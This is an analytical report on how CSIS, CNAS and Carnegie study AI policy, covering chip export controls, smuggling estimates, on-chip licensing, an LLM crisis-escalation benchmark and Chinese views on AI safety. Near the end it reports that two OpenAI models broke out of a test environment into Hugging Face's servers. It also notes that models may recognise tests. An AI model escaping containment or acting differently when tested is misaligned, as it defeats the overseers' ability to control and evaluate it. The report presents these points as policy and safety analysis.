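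Their worry about retaliation has some support. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 after new American tariffs, and in January 2026 it imposed controls on Japan. Its rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78% in two months. The four authors also cite a CSIS survey from March 2026 in which 56% of chip and technology companies reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence, and 54% said delays had lost them business. These figures are less persuasive than the trade data because companies that want faster licences have an interest in reporting such losses.

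By September 2026, some CSIS authors were stressing the limits of export controls. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concluded that controls could delay China but not secure lasting American leadership, and recommended combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment at home. *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, by a columnist who retired from CSIS that March, was more pessimistic, and argued that strict controls, loose controls and technical fixes all failed, which left only the option to "run faster".

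The government finally addressed renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", and linked sites count together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

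The rule addresses a problem CSIS had described three years earlier. It also fits awkwardly with the January policy, because an administration willing to consider selling H200s to China was now restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent chips elsewhere. BIS presented the change as aligning the rules on remote access with the limits on shipments. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland 2026), which assesses the consequences for industry and for competition with China, was on CSIS's website the day before the rule took effect.

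### Testing models in foreign-policy crises

The center also studies how the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies can adopt AI faster without being careless, according to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center*. A separate CSIS unit, the Futures Lab, has studied part of this problem experimentally by testing what language models recommend when asked how a state should act in a crisis. Benjamin Jensen directs the lab, which worked with Scale AI.

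Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) built the test in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* from 400 short scenarios, divided equally among military escalation, intervention in other countries, international cooperation and alliances. In one, a country rejects an old border treaty because the disputed land holds natural resources. The model must advise the country either to accept the border or to send troops quickly and then negotiate. Other scenarios add a middle option, such as a threat of force or a cyber operation.

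The researchers wrote each scenario about "Actor A" and "Actor B" and then inserted real countries, which produced 66,473 questions. The border dispute could be between India and Pakistan, France and Germany, or the United States and Mexico. Because only the names changed, the researchers could see whether a model treated countries differently in the same situation. At least two people who had not written a given scenario checked it for wording that might steer a model's answer.

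They tested seven models: two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x22B and the Chinese model Qwen2. Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude and GPT-4o. Jensen and Yasir Atalan later reported in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* that Qwen2 did so almost 45% of the time. The lab then added DeepSeek, and CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. American and Chinese officers who put the same problem to the same model might therefore get different advice.

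It is harder to say which advice would be wrong. Jensen and colleagues stressed that foreign policy has no answer key, and they suggested giving human experts the same scenarios in future work. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether 45% is reckless or ordinary. The scenarios also treat each state as a single decision-maker and offer only two or three choices, whereas a real adviser could propose others or ask for more information. The results are stronger evidence that models differ and that country names affect their advice than that any model is too aggressive. Developers have also since replaced the models tested.

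In May 2026, before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Jensen and Atalan described the escalatory tendencies of Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, as the main problem. The original test gives little support for singling out Chinese models. Llama and Gemini, both American, were about as escalatory as Qwen2, and DeepSeek was less so. A follow-up study of seven American and Chinese models provides better evidence. DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10% of crisis scenarios, and DeepSeek and Qwen chose to threaten their use about 20% of the time, more often than any other model. Both were also more likely to advise states to acquire nuclear weapons. Jensen and Atalan concluded that governments should test any model for such tendencies before using it in military or crisis decisions.

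### State laws and the United Nations

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, launched his plan for AI legislation at CSIS in June 2023. The center has also published work on how other governments approach AI rules. In October 2025, Hiroki Habuka presented Japan's flexible approach as a way to connect countries whose rules differ, and Laura Caroli and Matt Mande examined the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance for signs of a shift in global power. Mehta and Christopher Collins published a report on global governance in September 2026, timed for the US-China summit that month.

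Soon after he became director, Mehta entered the domestic dispute over state AI laws, arguing in a commentary of 12 December 2025 that targeting them undermines American technology leadership. Opponents of these laws commonly cite the same goal, arguing that a patchwork of rules slows American companies in their race with China. Mehta had previously worked on policy for two companies that such laws can affect. He criticised the White House again in June 2026, when he said on Bloomberg that a new Trump order on AI replicated existing efforts.

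## The Center for a New American Security and its AI project

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was already studying AI and war when it started a project on AI safety. Robert Work, vice chair of the congressional AI commission, co-chaired a CNAS task force on AI and national security with Sarah Sewall of IQT, an investment firm that serves the intelligence agencies. The task force contributed to an earlier initiative, described in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, on how AI might change the balance of power, the conduct of war and the stability of crises.

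In August 2022 CNAS launched a multi-year project called Artificial Intelligence Safety and Stability. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has funded it from the start. At the launch Paul Scharre, then CNAS's director of studies and now its executive vice president, called AI "powerful but brittle" and said the project would look for concrete ways to reduce the danger as governments adopted the technology. In February 2024 CNAS joined a consortium of more than 200 organizations working on AI safety with the US government.

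The project draws on four of CNAS's research programs: technology, defense, the Indo-Pacific, and energy and economics. A fifth, on transatlantic security, took part at first. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* lists five lines of work:

- risks from advanced AI, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, misalignment and loss of control
- compute governance, meaning the use of chips and data centers to influence who can build the most capable models
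- the US military's procedures for making its AI safe and trustworthy
- Chinese decision-making on AI, and how advances in AI add to the risks between the two countries
- economic tools for shaping how AI develops and spreads

A CNAS paper published in June 2025 used "Safety" in the project's name, but by October CNAS had replaced that word with "Security". CNAS (2025) used the new name without explaining it when announcing three new hires in December.

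The project still had a line of research on Russian decision-making in mid-2025 but has since dropped it, and its research on economic tools is new. Its compute work now aims to preserve American "advantage and leverage", a phrase that does not appear in the 2022 announcement. These changes bring the project closer to competition with China. But the current description also names misalignment and loss of control, while the original mentioned only "catastrophic AI failures". The new name alone is therefore poor evidence that CNAS has lost interest in safety.

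CNAS opened an AI Policy Lab on 10 November 2026. Its press release, carried by Targeted News Service, called the lab a "major expansion" of CNAS's work on AI. According to CNAS's *AI Policy Lab*, the lab will bring companies, researchers and officials together to develop policy. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its reports give only their authors' views.

### How military AI fails

An AI system that learns from examples can fail when a battlefield looks different from those examples, and an enemy has good reason to make it look different. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes how a Pentagon research team trained a system to detect approaching people and then asked eight Marines to get past it. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like, so it detected none of them, though a human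 sentry would have noticed a moving box.

A system can also work as trained and still do the wrong thing. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) warns of systems trained for tactical success without regard for strategic stability or escalation. If developers reward an air-defense system for every intruder it shoots down, for example, it may learn to fire on an unarmed surveillance drone from a nuclear power, which a human officer might have let pass. The system would still score well in any exercise that counted only the intruders it shot down. Testing is even harder if a model can recognize that it may be in a test.

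CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) addresses this gap by examining how the Pentagon should test and evaluate AI and autonomous systems. Traditional weapons testing suits a missile, whose design stays fixed for years. Software changes with each update, and an AI system's behavior can change with its surroundings, so passing a test in one setting is weak evidence that it will work in another. These are reasons to test a system throughout its life, including under deliberate attack, and to measure how its users respond when it is wrong.

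The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, which cites CNAS's work on testing, says the Pentagon lacks standardized, comprehensive safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended or adaptive uses. Without them, the Pentagon may buy models that underperform or introduce avoidable weaknesses.

That finding matters for a more recent CNAS paper on military AI, *Behind the Front Line*, which Josh Wallin and Carlton Haelig published in September 2026 on near-term opportunities to use AI agents across the department. Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and existing benchmarks cover that kind of open-ended use worst. Keeping agents away from combat, as the title implies, limits the harm from a single mistake, but an agent that sends ammunition to the wrong place could still cause a defeat.

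### How AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to retaliate. AI could weaken that belief by helping an enemy find mobile launchers or submarines. It could also shorten the time leaders have to decide, or give them false warnings that they trust too much. But better analysis of sensor data could help leaders dismiss false alarms.

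CNAS's "Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability" argues that, without clear guidance, the military could miss valuable uses of AI or, worse, adopt it in ways that undermine deterrence and the safety of nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) treats the problem as a rivalry among the United States, China and Russia. A third power complicates matters because a step meant to warn one rival can alarm the other.

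This could go wrong even if no AI system can launch anything. For example, two nuclear-armed countries, A and B, could be in a standoff at sea.

1. B moves its mobile missile launchers out of their bases, as a precaution against attack.
2. A's AI system, which analyzes satellite images, has seen few such movements outside exercises. It classifies this one as preparation for a launch.
3. A's commanders have minutes to respond. The system has been right in every drill, so they believe it and put their bombers on higher alert.
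4. B's warning system detects the bombers and raises its estimate that an attack is coming. B's leaders also realize that A must have been tracking their launchers, and fear losing them.
5. B gives local commanders authority to launch if they lose contact with the capital.
6. A intercepts signs of that order and takes it as proof that its system was right all along.

The congressional commission had recommended that only humans be allowed to authorize nuclear use, but that rule would not have prevented the escalation here, because people made every decision. The weak point is the second step, where even a very accurate system can fail. Suppose it recognizes 99% of real launch preparations and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless movements. If one movement in 1,000 is a real preparation, out of 100,000 movements it will correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its alarms will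 be real. A commander who has heard that the system is "99% accurate" is likely to think that most of them are.

The numbers are invented, real commanders would have other sources of information, and several of the steps require the leaders to assume the worst. Still, the example shows where a remedy could help. Testers could include crisis behavior in their trials and report how often an alarm is false. B could tell A in advance that dispersing launchers is routine. An older CNAS paper, *AI and International Stability*, explored such confidence-building measures on the grounds that every country has an interest in preventing accidental war. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* lists shared AI safety standards and promises to keep AI out of certain systems among its options. Such promises are hard to verify because an inspector cannot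 see from outside what software a command center runs.

### Counting smuggled chips

The project's compute work includes an attempt to measure how much smuggling undermines American export controls. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median would represent about 10% of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%. Erich Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Tim Fist works at the Institute for Progress and holds an adjunct post at CNAS, so CNAS was drawing on expertise from more specialized organizations.

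The news site The Information reported one of the cases behind the estimate. A company in eastern China wanted around 2,400 Nvidia H100 chips, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company in Malaysia, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a local data center in case Nvidia sent inspectors. The chips arrived in Malaysia and went on to China some weeks later. Other sellers told reporters that they relabeled shipments as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips or servers, some of them probably fake.

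No one can simply add up such cases, because successful smugglers stay hidden. The two researchers instead modeled two routes into China. In one, many small sellers buy chips through shell companies. In the other, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy in bulk and send part of the order on. They gave each input a range:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers in China | 38 | 150 |
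| Chips per seller per month | 17 | 1,000 |
| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 | 10 |
| Chips each front buys per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share each front sends to China | 40% | 99% |

A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a random value for each input and multiplied the values together. The model gave a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024 and a 20% chance that both routes did. The remaining 5% allowed for the whole framework being wrong.

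The result therefore depends mostly on the small sellers. The geometric middle of each range is about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month each, or nearly 120,000 chips a year in total. But the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected implied an average of about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of the range they used. At that rate, 75 sellers would bring in 15,000 chips a year. They had reason to go higher, since reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Even so, most of the estimate comes from a judgment about how common big deals are. They acknowledged the uncertainty and said their approach probably understates the difficulties smugglers face. Their claim that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips is stronger than their model supports, since under the model that figure is only more likely than not.

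*Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips, measured in H100 equivalents, had been diverted to China through the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimated 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS figure. This agreement is only limited support for that figure, because Epoch AI reused CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers and their sales.

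In the other, more independent half of its work, Epoch AI counted chips that prosecutors or journalists say left legitimate channels, and reached a total of almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Nearly all of them come from two cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported. Courts have not yet tested many of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Both cases involve many of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, launched in December 2024, so they are better evidence about 2025 than about the year CNAS studied. If the Megaspeed allegations are true, they also suggest that cloud companies were a more important route than CNAS had assumed.

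Grunewald and Fist blamed weak enforcement. BIS spent $55 million on enforcement in 2024, while smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals. One BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Exporters also had little incentive to ask where their chips ended up, because they faced criminal penalties only for willful violations.

They proposed that Congress raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million and reward whistleblowers. They also proposed that intelligence agencies share leads and that chip companies vet their customers more thoroughly. Owners would have to report to BIS when they moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months. These proposals would be useful even if the true number of smuggled chips were near the low end of the estimated range, because better records would show how large the problem is.

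### Controls built into chips

They also proposed chips whose location can be verified. One method uses the speed of light. A trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 3,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't establish that the chip is farther away, since the network may be congested, but a chip that never replies quickly deserves an inspection. By September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was describing location verification as a key proposal for enforcing the controls.

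Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers had set out a broader version of the idea, called "on-chip governance", in CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). They argued that export controls alone have to be very broad to work, which hurts American companies and encourages foreign manufacturers to remove American technology from their supply chains. They said security features on the chips would allow narrower rules.

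An expiring license is one such feature. Each month a licensing authority would send every chip a short signed file with the chip's ID and an expiry date. The chip would check the signature and the date before running at full speed. If smugglers took a chip to Shenzhen, the authority would stop renewing its license, and within a month the chip would slow down or stop. The authority would not need to see what the owner was computing, which supports CNAS's claim that such features can protect users' privacy. A feature that measured how long a model had trained would reveal more about the owner's computing.

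The security objections are serious. Anyone who stole the authority's key, or found a flaw in the check, could threaten to shut down data centers across the world, including American ones. Smugglers also have the chip in their hands and can spend months attacking it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) concedes that a switch in firmware, the software built into a chip, might not survive a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip, each checking the license separately, so that an attacker would have to defeat them all. This would make smuggling harder but would not protect against a stolen key, and it would work only for chips that manufacturers have yet to design.

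Trade is the other difficulty. A foreign government may not want to run its hospitals or armed forces on chips that Washington can turn off. If enough customers felt this way, on-chip governance would drive them away from American technology, the outcome it was meant to avoid. The report recommended that the US government offset chip companies' costs with advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it, according to IAPS's *Secure, Governable Chips*. It also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a group of agencies on the question. Advance purchases would pay for the engineering but would not make foreign buyers trust the off-switch. Requiring several countries to approve its use might help, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* says hardware could support this.

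Aarne and his co-authors also expected the mechanisms to take up to four years to develop and another four to reach enough of the world's chips. Chips already in Chinese data centers would be unaffected.

In *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed for CNAS a simpler way for the United States to keep the ability to cut off China's access to chips. A cloud provider can cut off a customer, but nobody can recall a chip after selling it. The government has since moved in the opposite direction, and its November 2026 rule restricts renting too.

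On-chip governance also shows why compute appeals to people with quite different worries. The same license that disables a smuggled chip could also stop an American company's training run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* gives the example of developers who find that their run is producing dangerous, power-seeking systems. CNAS presents compute governance mainly as a source of American leverage, but also as a way to govern the most capable models.

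### Chinese models

In 2026 CNAS shifted its focus from China's chip purchases to the AI models China builds. *Red Lines* argues that advanced Chinese AI systems are a serious and growing threat to American national security, and that at least seven Chinese developers now make such systems. Its author consulted dozens of people from government, industry and civil society through expert interviews and a roundtable at CNAS.

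Interviews are a good way to learn what officials fear and which remedies they would accept. They are weaker evidence about the models, because someone who worries about hidden flaws in Chinese software may never have tested for them. The threat also covers several problems. A Chinese company that runs a model on its own servers can collect what users type. A model that an American company downloads and runs itself sends nothing to China, but it could still contain a planted weakness or give slanted answers. A capable model from any country could help criminals anywhere if it has poor safeguards.

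Each problem needs its own remedy. The US government can ban Chinese models from government networks fairly easily, but it would struggle to keep them out of private companies, because many Chinese developers publish their model weights and anyone can copy, modify and rename them. Independent testing would help with planted weaknesses and poor safeguards, and the same tests could cover American models. China may itself reduce the supply of its models. CNAS reported in late 2026 that China had drafted export controls suggesting it might be moving away from open weights.

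*Adversarial Distillation* deals with how Chinese developers may be catching up. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions, for example on programming, and train another model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when a rival does it without permission, typically through many accounts that hide who is asking. This matters for export controls because the rival needs less computing power than it would to develop the same skills independently.

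CNAS's report describes distillation as part of a national strategy in which the Chinese Communist Party is pursuing every means to strengthen its AI. Chinese companies would have a commercial reason to copy a better product even without such a strategy, so evidence that a company did it is not evidence that Beijing ordered it. It is also hard to tell how much distillation helps, because a model trained on another's answers still needs its own chips and basic training, and similar answers can come from similar data. The best evidence is in the American companies' records of who used their models and how. Those companies would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors, and CNAS is connected to one of them through its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, who joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2025.

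American developers can hinder distillation by verifying customers' identities, limiting how many questions an account may ask, and looking for groups of accounts that ask similar questions. They could also share their findings with each other. These measures put some burden on honest customers, and a patient rival could spread its questions over more accounts or buy answers from a third party. As with chip smuggling, enforcement can probably make distillation slower and more expensive but not stop it.

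## The Carnegie Endowment's work on China's AI rules and on international institutions

CNAS mostly studies Chinese AI as something for the United States to slow down or defend against. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace have focused more on how China governs the technology. American politicians often invoke China's rules, as Chuck Schumer did in 2023 when he warned against letting a rival "write the rules of the road". Matt Sheehan (2023) complained in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made* that such commentary rarely engages with what the rules contain.

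### The China AI Initiative

Sheehan and Scott Singer direct Carnegie's China AI Initiative, which is part of its technology and Asia programs. The initiative's staff analyze China's AI industry, robotics and regulation, host talks between American and Chinese experts, and support other analysts of Chinese AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*. Singer specializes in AI safety and diplomacy and convenes Track II dialogues. Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a reporter, and reads and speaks Mandarin. The congressional AI commission cited his research, according to his website. Their colleagues cover subjects such as biosecurity and industrial policy.

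The initiative works from Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data. Fieldwork can correct conclusions drawn from documents. When Chinese regulators softened their rules on generative AI in 2023, Sheehan thought they would interfere less with companies. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he learned from entrepreneurs that officials were still constantly testing models and changing what counted as unacceptable content from week to week, as he told Alex Colville (2024) in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*.

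This kind of research depends on access, so an analyst who needs visas, interviews and Chinese partners for a dialogue has some reason to avoid giving offense. But much of the evidence is in published Chinese texts, which other people can check.

### How a face-swap video became a regulation

Sheehan works backward from finished regulations. He lists the terms and requirements in a rule, then searches state media, academic articles and government documents for where each one first appeared. From this he built a model he calls the "policy funnel". Its four layers are real-world events, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, a "world of ideas" where scholars, journalists and companies argue, and the party and state bureaucracies. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers before they become rules.

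China's 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video, passed through all four. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) begins the regulation's story in February 2019, when an internet user known as Face Change Bro replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television series. The video went viral and set off arguments about copyright, actors' incomes and ethics. He took it down within two days and apologized. In April, a legislative subcommittee proposed adding a ban on such fabrications to the civil code's provisions on people's likenesses.

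Ideology shaped how Chinese officials understood deepfakes. The party had long controlled which stories the public saw, and realistic fake videos threatened that control as well as the privacy of actresses. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which mainly regulates online content, therefore took responsibility for deepfakes.

The CAC did not know the technology well, so in early 2019 it asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee. The committee brought in companies and universities, collected examples of deepfake software and began working out how to test tools that detect fakes. Journalists looked abroad for ideas, and one Beijing newspaper cited a Carnegie video on how countries should tackle deepfakes. The technology company Tencent disliked the word "deepfake" and promoted "deep synthesis" instead. Regulators adopted the new term and applied their rule to a much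 wider range of AI-generated content.

The bureaucracy had already issued a stopgap rule in November 2019 requiring labels on fake audio and video. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee called for measures on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. The CAC published a draft in January 2022 and signed the final version that November with the industry and public security ministries. The rule took effect on 10 January 2023, almost four years after the video. Providers had to watermark generated content, add a visible label if it might mislead people, verify users' real names and file details with a government registry of algorithms. They also had to keep content in line with the "correct political direction".

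OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the ministries signed. The CAC decided the new rule was inadequate for chatbots and had another draft ready by April 2023.

People outside government could also add requirements that had little to do with political control. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on work by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous schedules. Public anger followed, and the next year China adopted a rule on recommendation algorithms that required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose hours an algorithm sets.

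Sheehan's method is biased toward ideas that succeeded because it starts from adopted rules. Scholars and companies may have made many proposals that officials ignored. The evidence for Tencent's influence is good, since Chinese writers had not used "deep synthesis" before 2020. The evidence that Xi took little part in the details is weaker. Sheehan inferred it from state media, which did not credit Xi with directing the rules, and from the absence of the uncompromising style he associates with Xi's interventions.

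The model also fits some years better than others. By September 2024, Sheehan thought top party bodies wanted a more direct role because they now saw AI as a matter of national power. He had hoped the funnel would help predict policy, but its record is mixed. In 2023 he thought a draft of a national AI law could appear that year or the next, but the government delayed it. He also thought the CAC's lead might become less secure as regulation moved beyond online content. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, later challenged the CAC, but Sheehan had not listed it among the main players, and the CAC kept control of content rules.

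### Control, growth and China's view of its own strength

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, offered a broader explanation of why the rules tighten and loosen. China's leaders relax controls to favor growth when they think the country is behind in technology, and reassert control when they feel strong. The economy also matters, because leaders have more room to punish companies when growth is high.

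| Period | Beijing's view of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind but catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, first binding AI rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, high youth unemployment | Looser rules |
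| From early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Undecided |

Carnegie's best example of how China makes AI rules is its regulation of generative AI. In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published a draft requiring companies to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could do. Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July was much milder. The economic planning agency signed it second of seven bodies, after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures reflects influence.

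The theory fits this episode well, but it rests on few cases, and two of them fit it poorly. Singer and Sheehan wrote that technological confidence and the economy had moved together until 2025. Yet in the first period the economy grew steadily while leaders believed China was behind, and the crackdown began in 2020, a year of very low growth. Beijing was also targeting private tutoring companies then, which suggests that a general political campaign may explain the period just as well as any judgment about AI.

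Since July 2025, China has moved toward both tighter control of AI and faster growth. Mandatory labels for AI-generated content were due to start in September 2025, and regulators drafted a rule on AI companions that could burden chatbot makers considerably. CNAS also reported draft export controls on models. To promote growth, the government published AI+, its plan to spread AI through the economy. In summer 2026, leading Chinese developers were still giving away the weights of their strongest models. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, an article on the website of the party journal *Qiushi* (求是网, 2026), called in a single sentence for both room for industry to experiment and safety red lines that no one may cross.

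Singer and Sheehan expected a period like this because they thought confidence and the economy were now pushing policy in opposite directions. But this means their theory was compatible with almost any mixture of policies. A clearer test would come if the economy recovered while Chinese AI stayed strong, because the theory predicts that controls would then tighten noticeably. The rule on AI companions fits a different explanation better. Sheehan says its drafters were concerned with addiction and psychological harm. In 2023 he described protecting people from the effects of AI as a goal of Chinese regulation in its own right, and officials can pursue that goal whether they feel strong or weak.

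### Did the rules hold Chinese labs back?

Carnegie's account of Chinese policy is evidence against the argument, often made by American companies and politicians, that regulating AI would give China the lead. China had binding rules on algorithms and generated content before most other countries, and its labs still caught up. They had to file details of their models, assess them for security risks and keep the models' answers within political limits. The number of generative AI services filed with the CAC rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024, and DeepSeek reached the frontier at the start of 2025.

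Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier of AI. Zhou Li reported in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026) that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, fourth of 189 models. Another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, outscored leading American models on a test of finding software vulnerabilities.

The best objection is that Chinese labs caught up after Beijing had dropped its harshest requirements, and Singer and Sheehan themselves say Beijing loosened the rules deliberately to help the labs. On this view, the Chinese case shows that a government worried about falling behind should relax its rules. Nobody can observe how far ahead the labs would be without any rules, and the lack of this kind of comparison also weakens the long-term case for export controls.

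The objection limits the argument but does not refute it. Singer and Sheehan called even the softened rules "still highly burdensome", and the entrepreneurs in Shanghai described intrusive enforcement. But most of the burden concerns what a model may say to the public. A lab can train the most capable model it can build and then filter its answers before release. A law that made developers prove a model safe before training it further could slow research much more. China's experience therefore counts against the claim that any serious regulation is ruinous, but it provides little evidence about the effects of strict safety rules.

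### Chinese views on loss of control

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A party document that calls for AI *anquan* may be about a cyberattack, a chatbot that discusses Tiananmen, or a model that escapes human control. For years officials mostly had political content and national security in mind, so foreign readers could easily assume agreement that did not exist.

In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) traced how concern about catastrophic risk spread from scientists to the Communist Party. In 2021 Gao Wen, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI, argued in a coauthored paper that AI that improved itself until it far exceeded human abilities would be catastrophic without countermeasures. The same year an expert committee under the science ministry wrote that AI must always remain under human control. After ChatGPT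 appeared, Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, joined Western scientists in warning of human extinction. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeated the principle of human control. China signed the declaration of Britain's AI safety summit a few weeks later, though Sheehan pointed out that Beijing wanted to be included in any case.

Sheehan's most careful reading was of a July 2024 party decision that called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The call appeared in a section on public safety, in a passage on disaster prevention, after food, drugs and biological hazards. The document discussed political content elsewhere. Sheehan concluded that the party was thinking of AI as a possible source of large-scale accidents, but he could not establish which accidents. An official explanation mentioned jobs and privacy, while an article in the *People's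 Daily* called for research on the safety of large general-purpose models.

Later texts were more explicit. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan writes in a summary that it shows growing concern about open-source models, the labor market and loss of control over advanced systems. The framework guides companies and regulators but does not bind them.

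In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, printed Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also understand "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence.

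The rest of the essay supports a cautious reading. The warning is one sentence, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives more space to the gap between rich and poor countries and to geopolitical rivalry. The article on *Qiushi*'s website, which presents the essay's proposals, recommends monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control, but it does not ask developers to slow down. It predicts no broad agreement soon, so it advises countries to start cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, a list that does not include loss of control.

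Chinese writers can also use the danger to criticize the United States. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), also on *Qiushi*'s website, called the incident an example of what American neglect of safety leads to. The article described the risk of losing control in detail and included a skeptic's view, so the worry may well be sincere. Still, criticism of a rival is weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept for its own companies.

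Chinese officials have acted with less urgency than these texts express. For talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss safety, while China sent mostly foreign-affairs officials with other priorities. The talks stalled. CAC teams that audited Chinese models paid close attention to answers on politically sensitive questions. In 2025 the authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees gave up their passports, but the aim was to protect secrets.

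China has taken some steps on safety itself. Sixteen Chinese companies made voluntary safety commitments around the time of R1's release, and a few weeks later the China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible.

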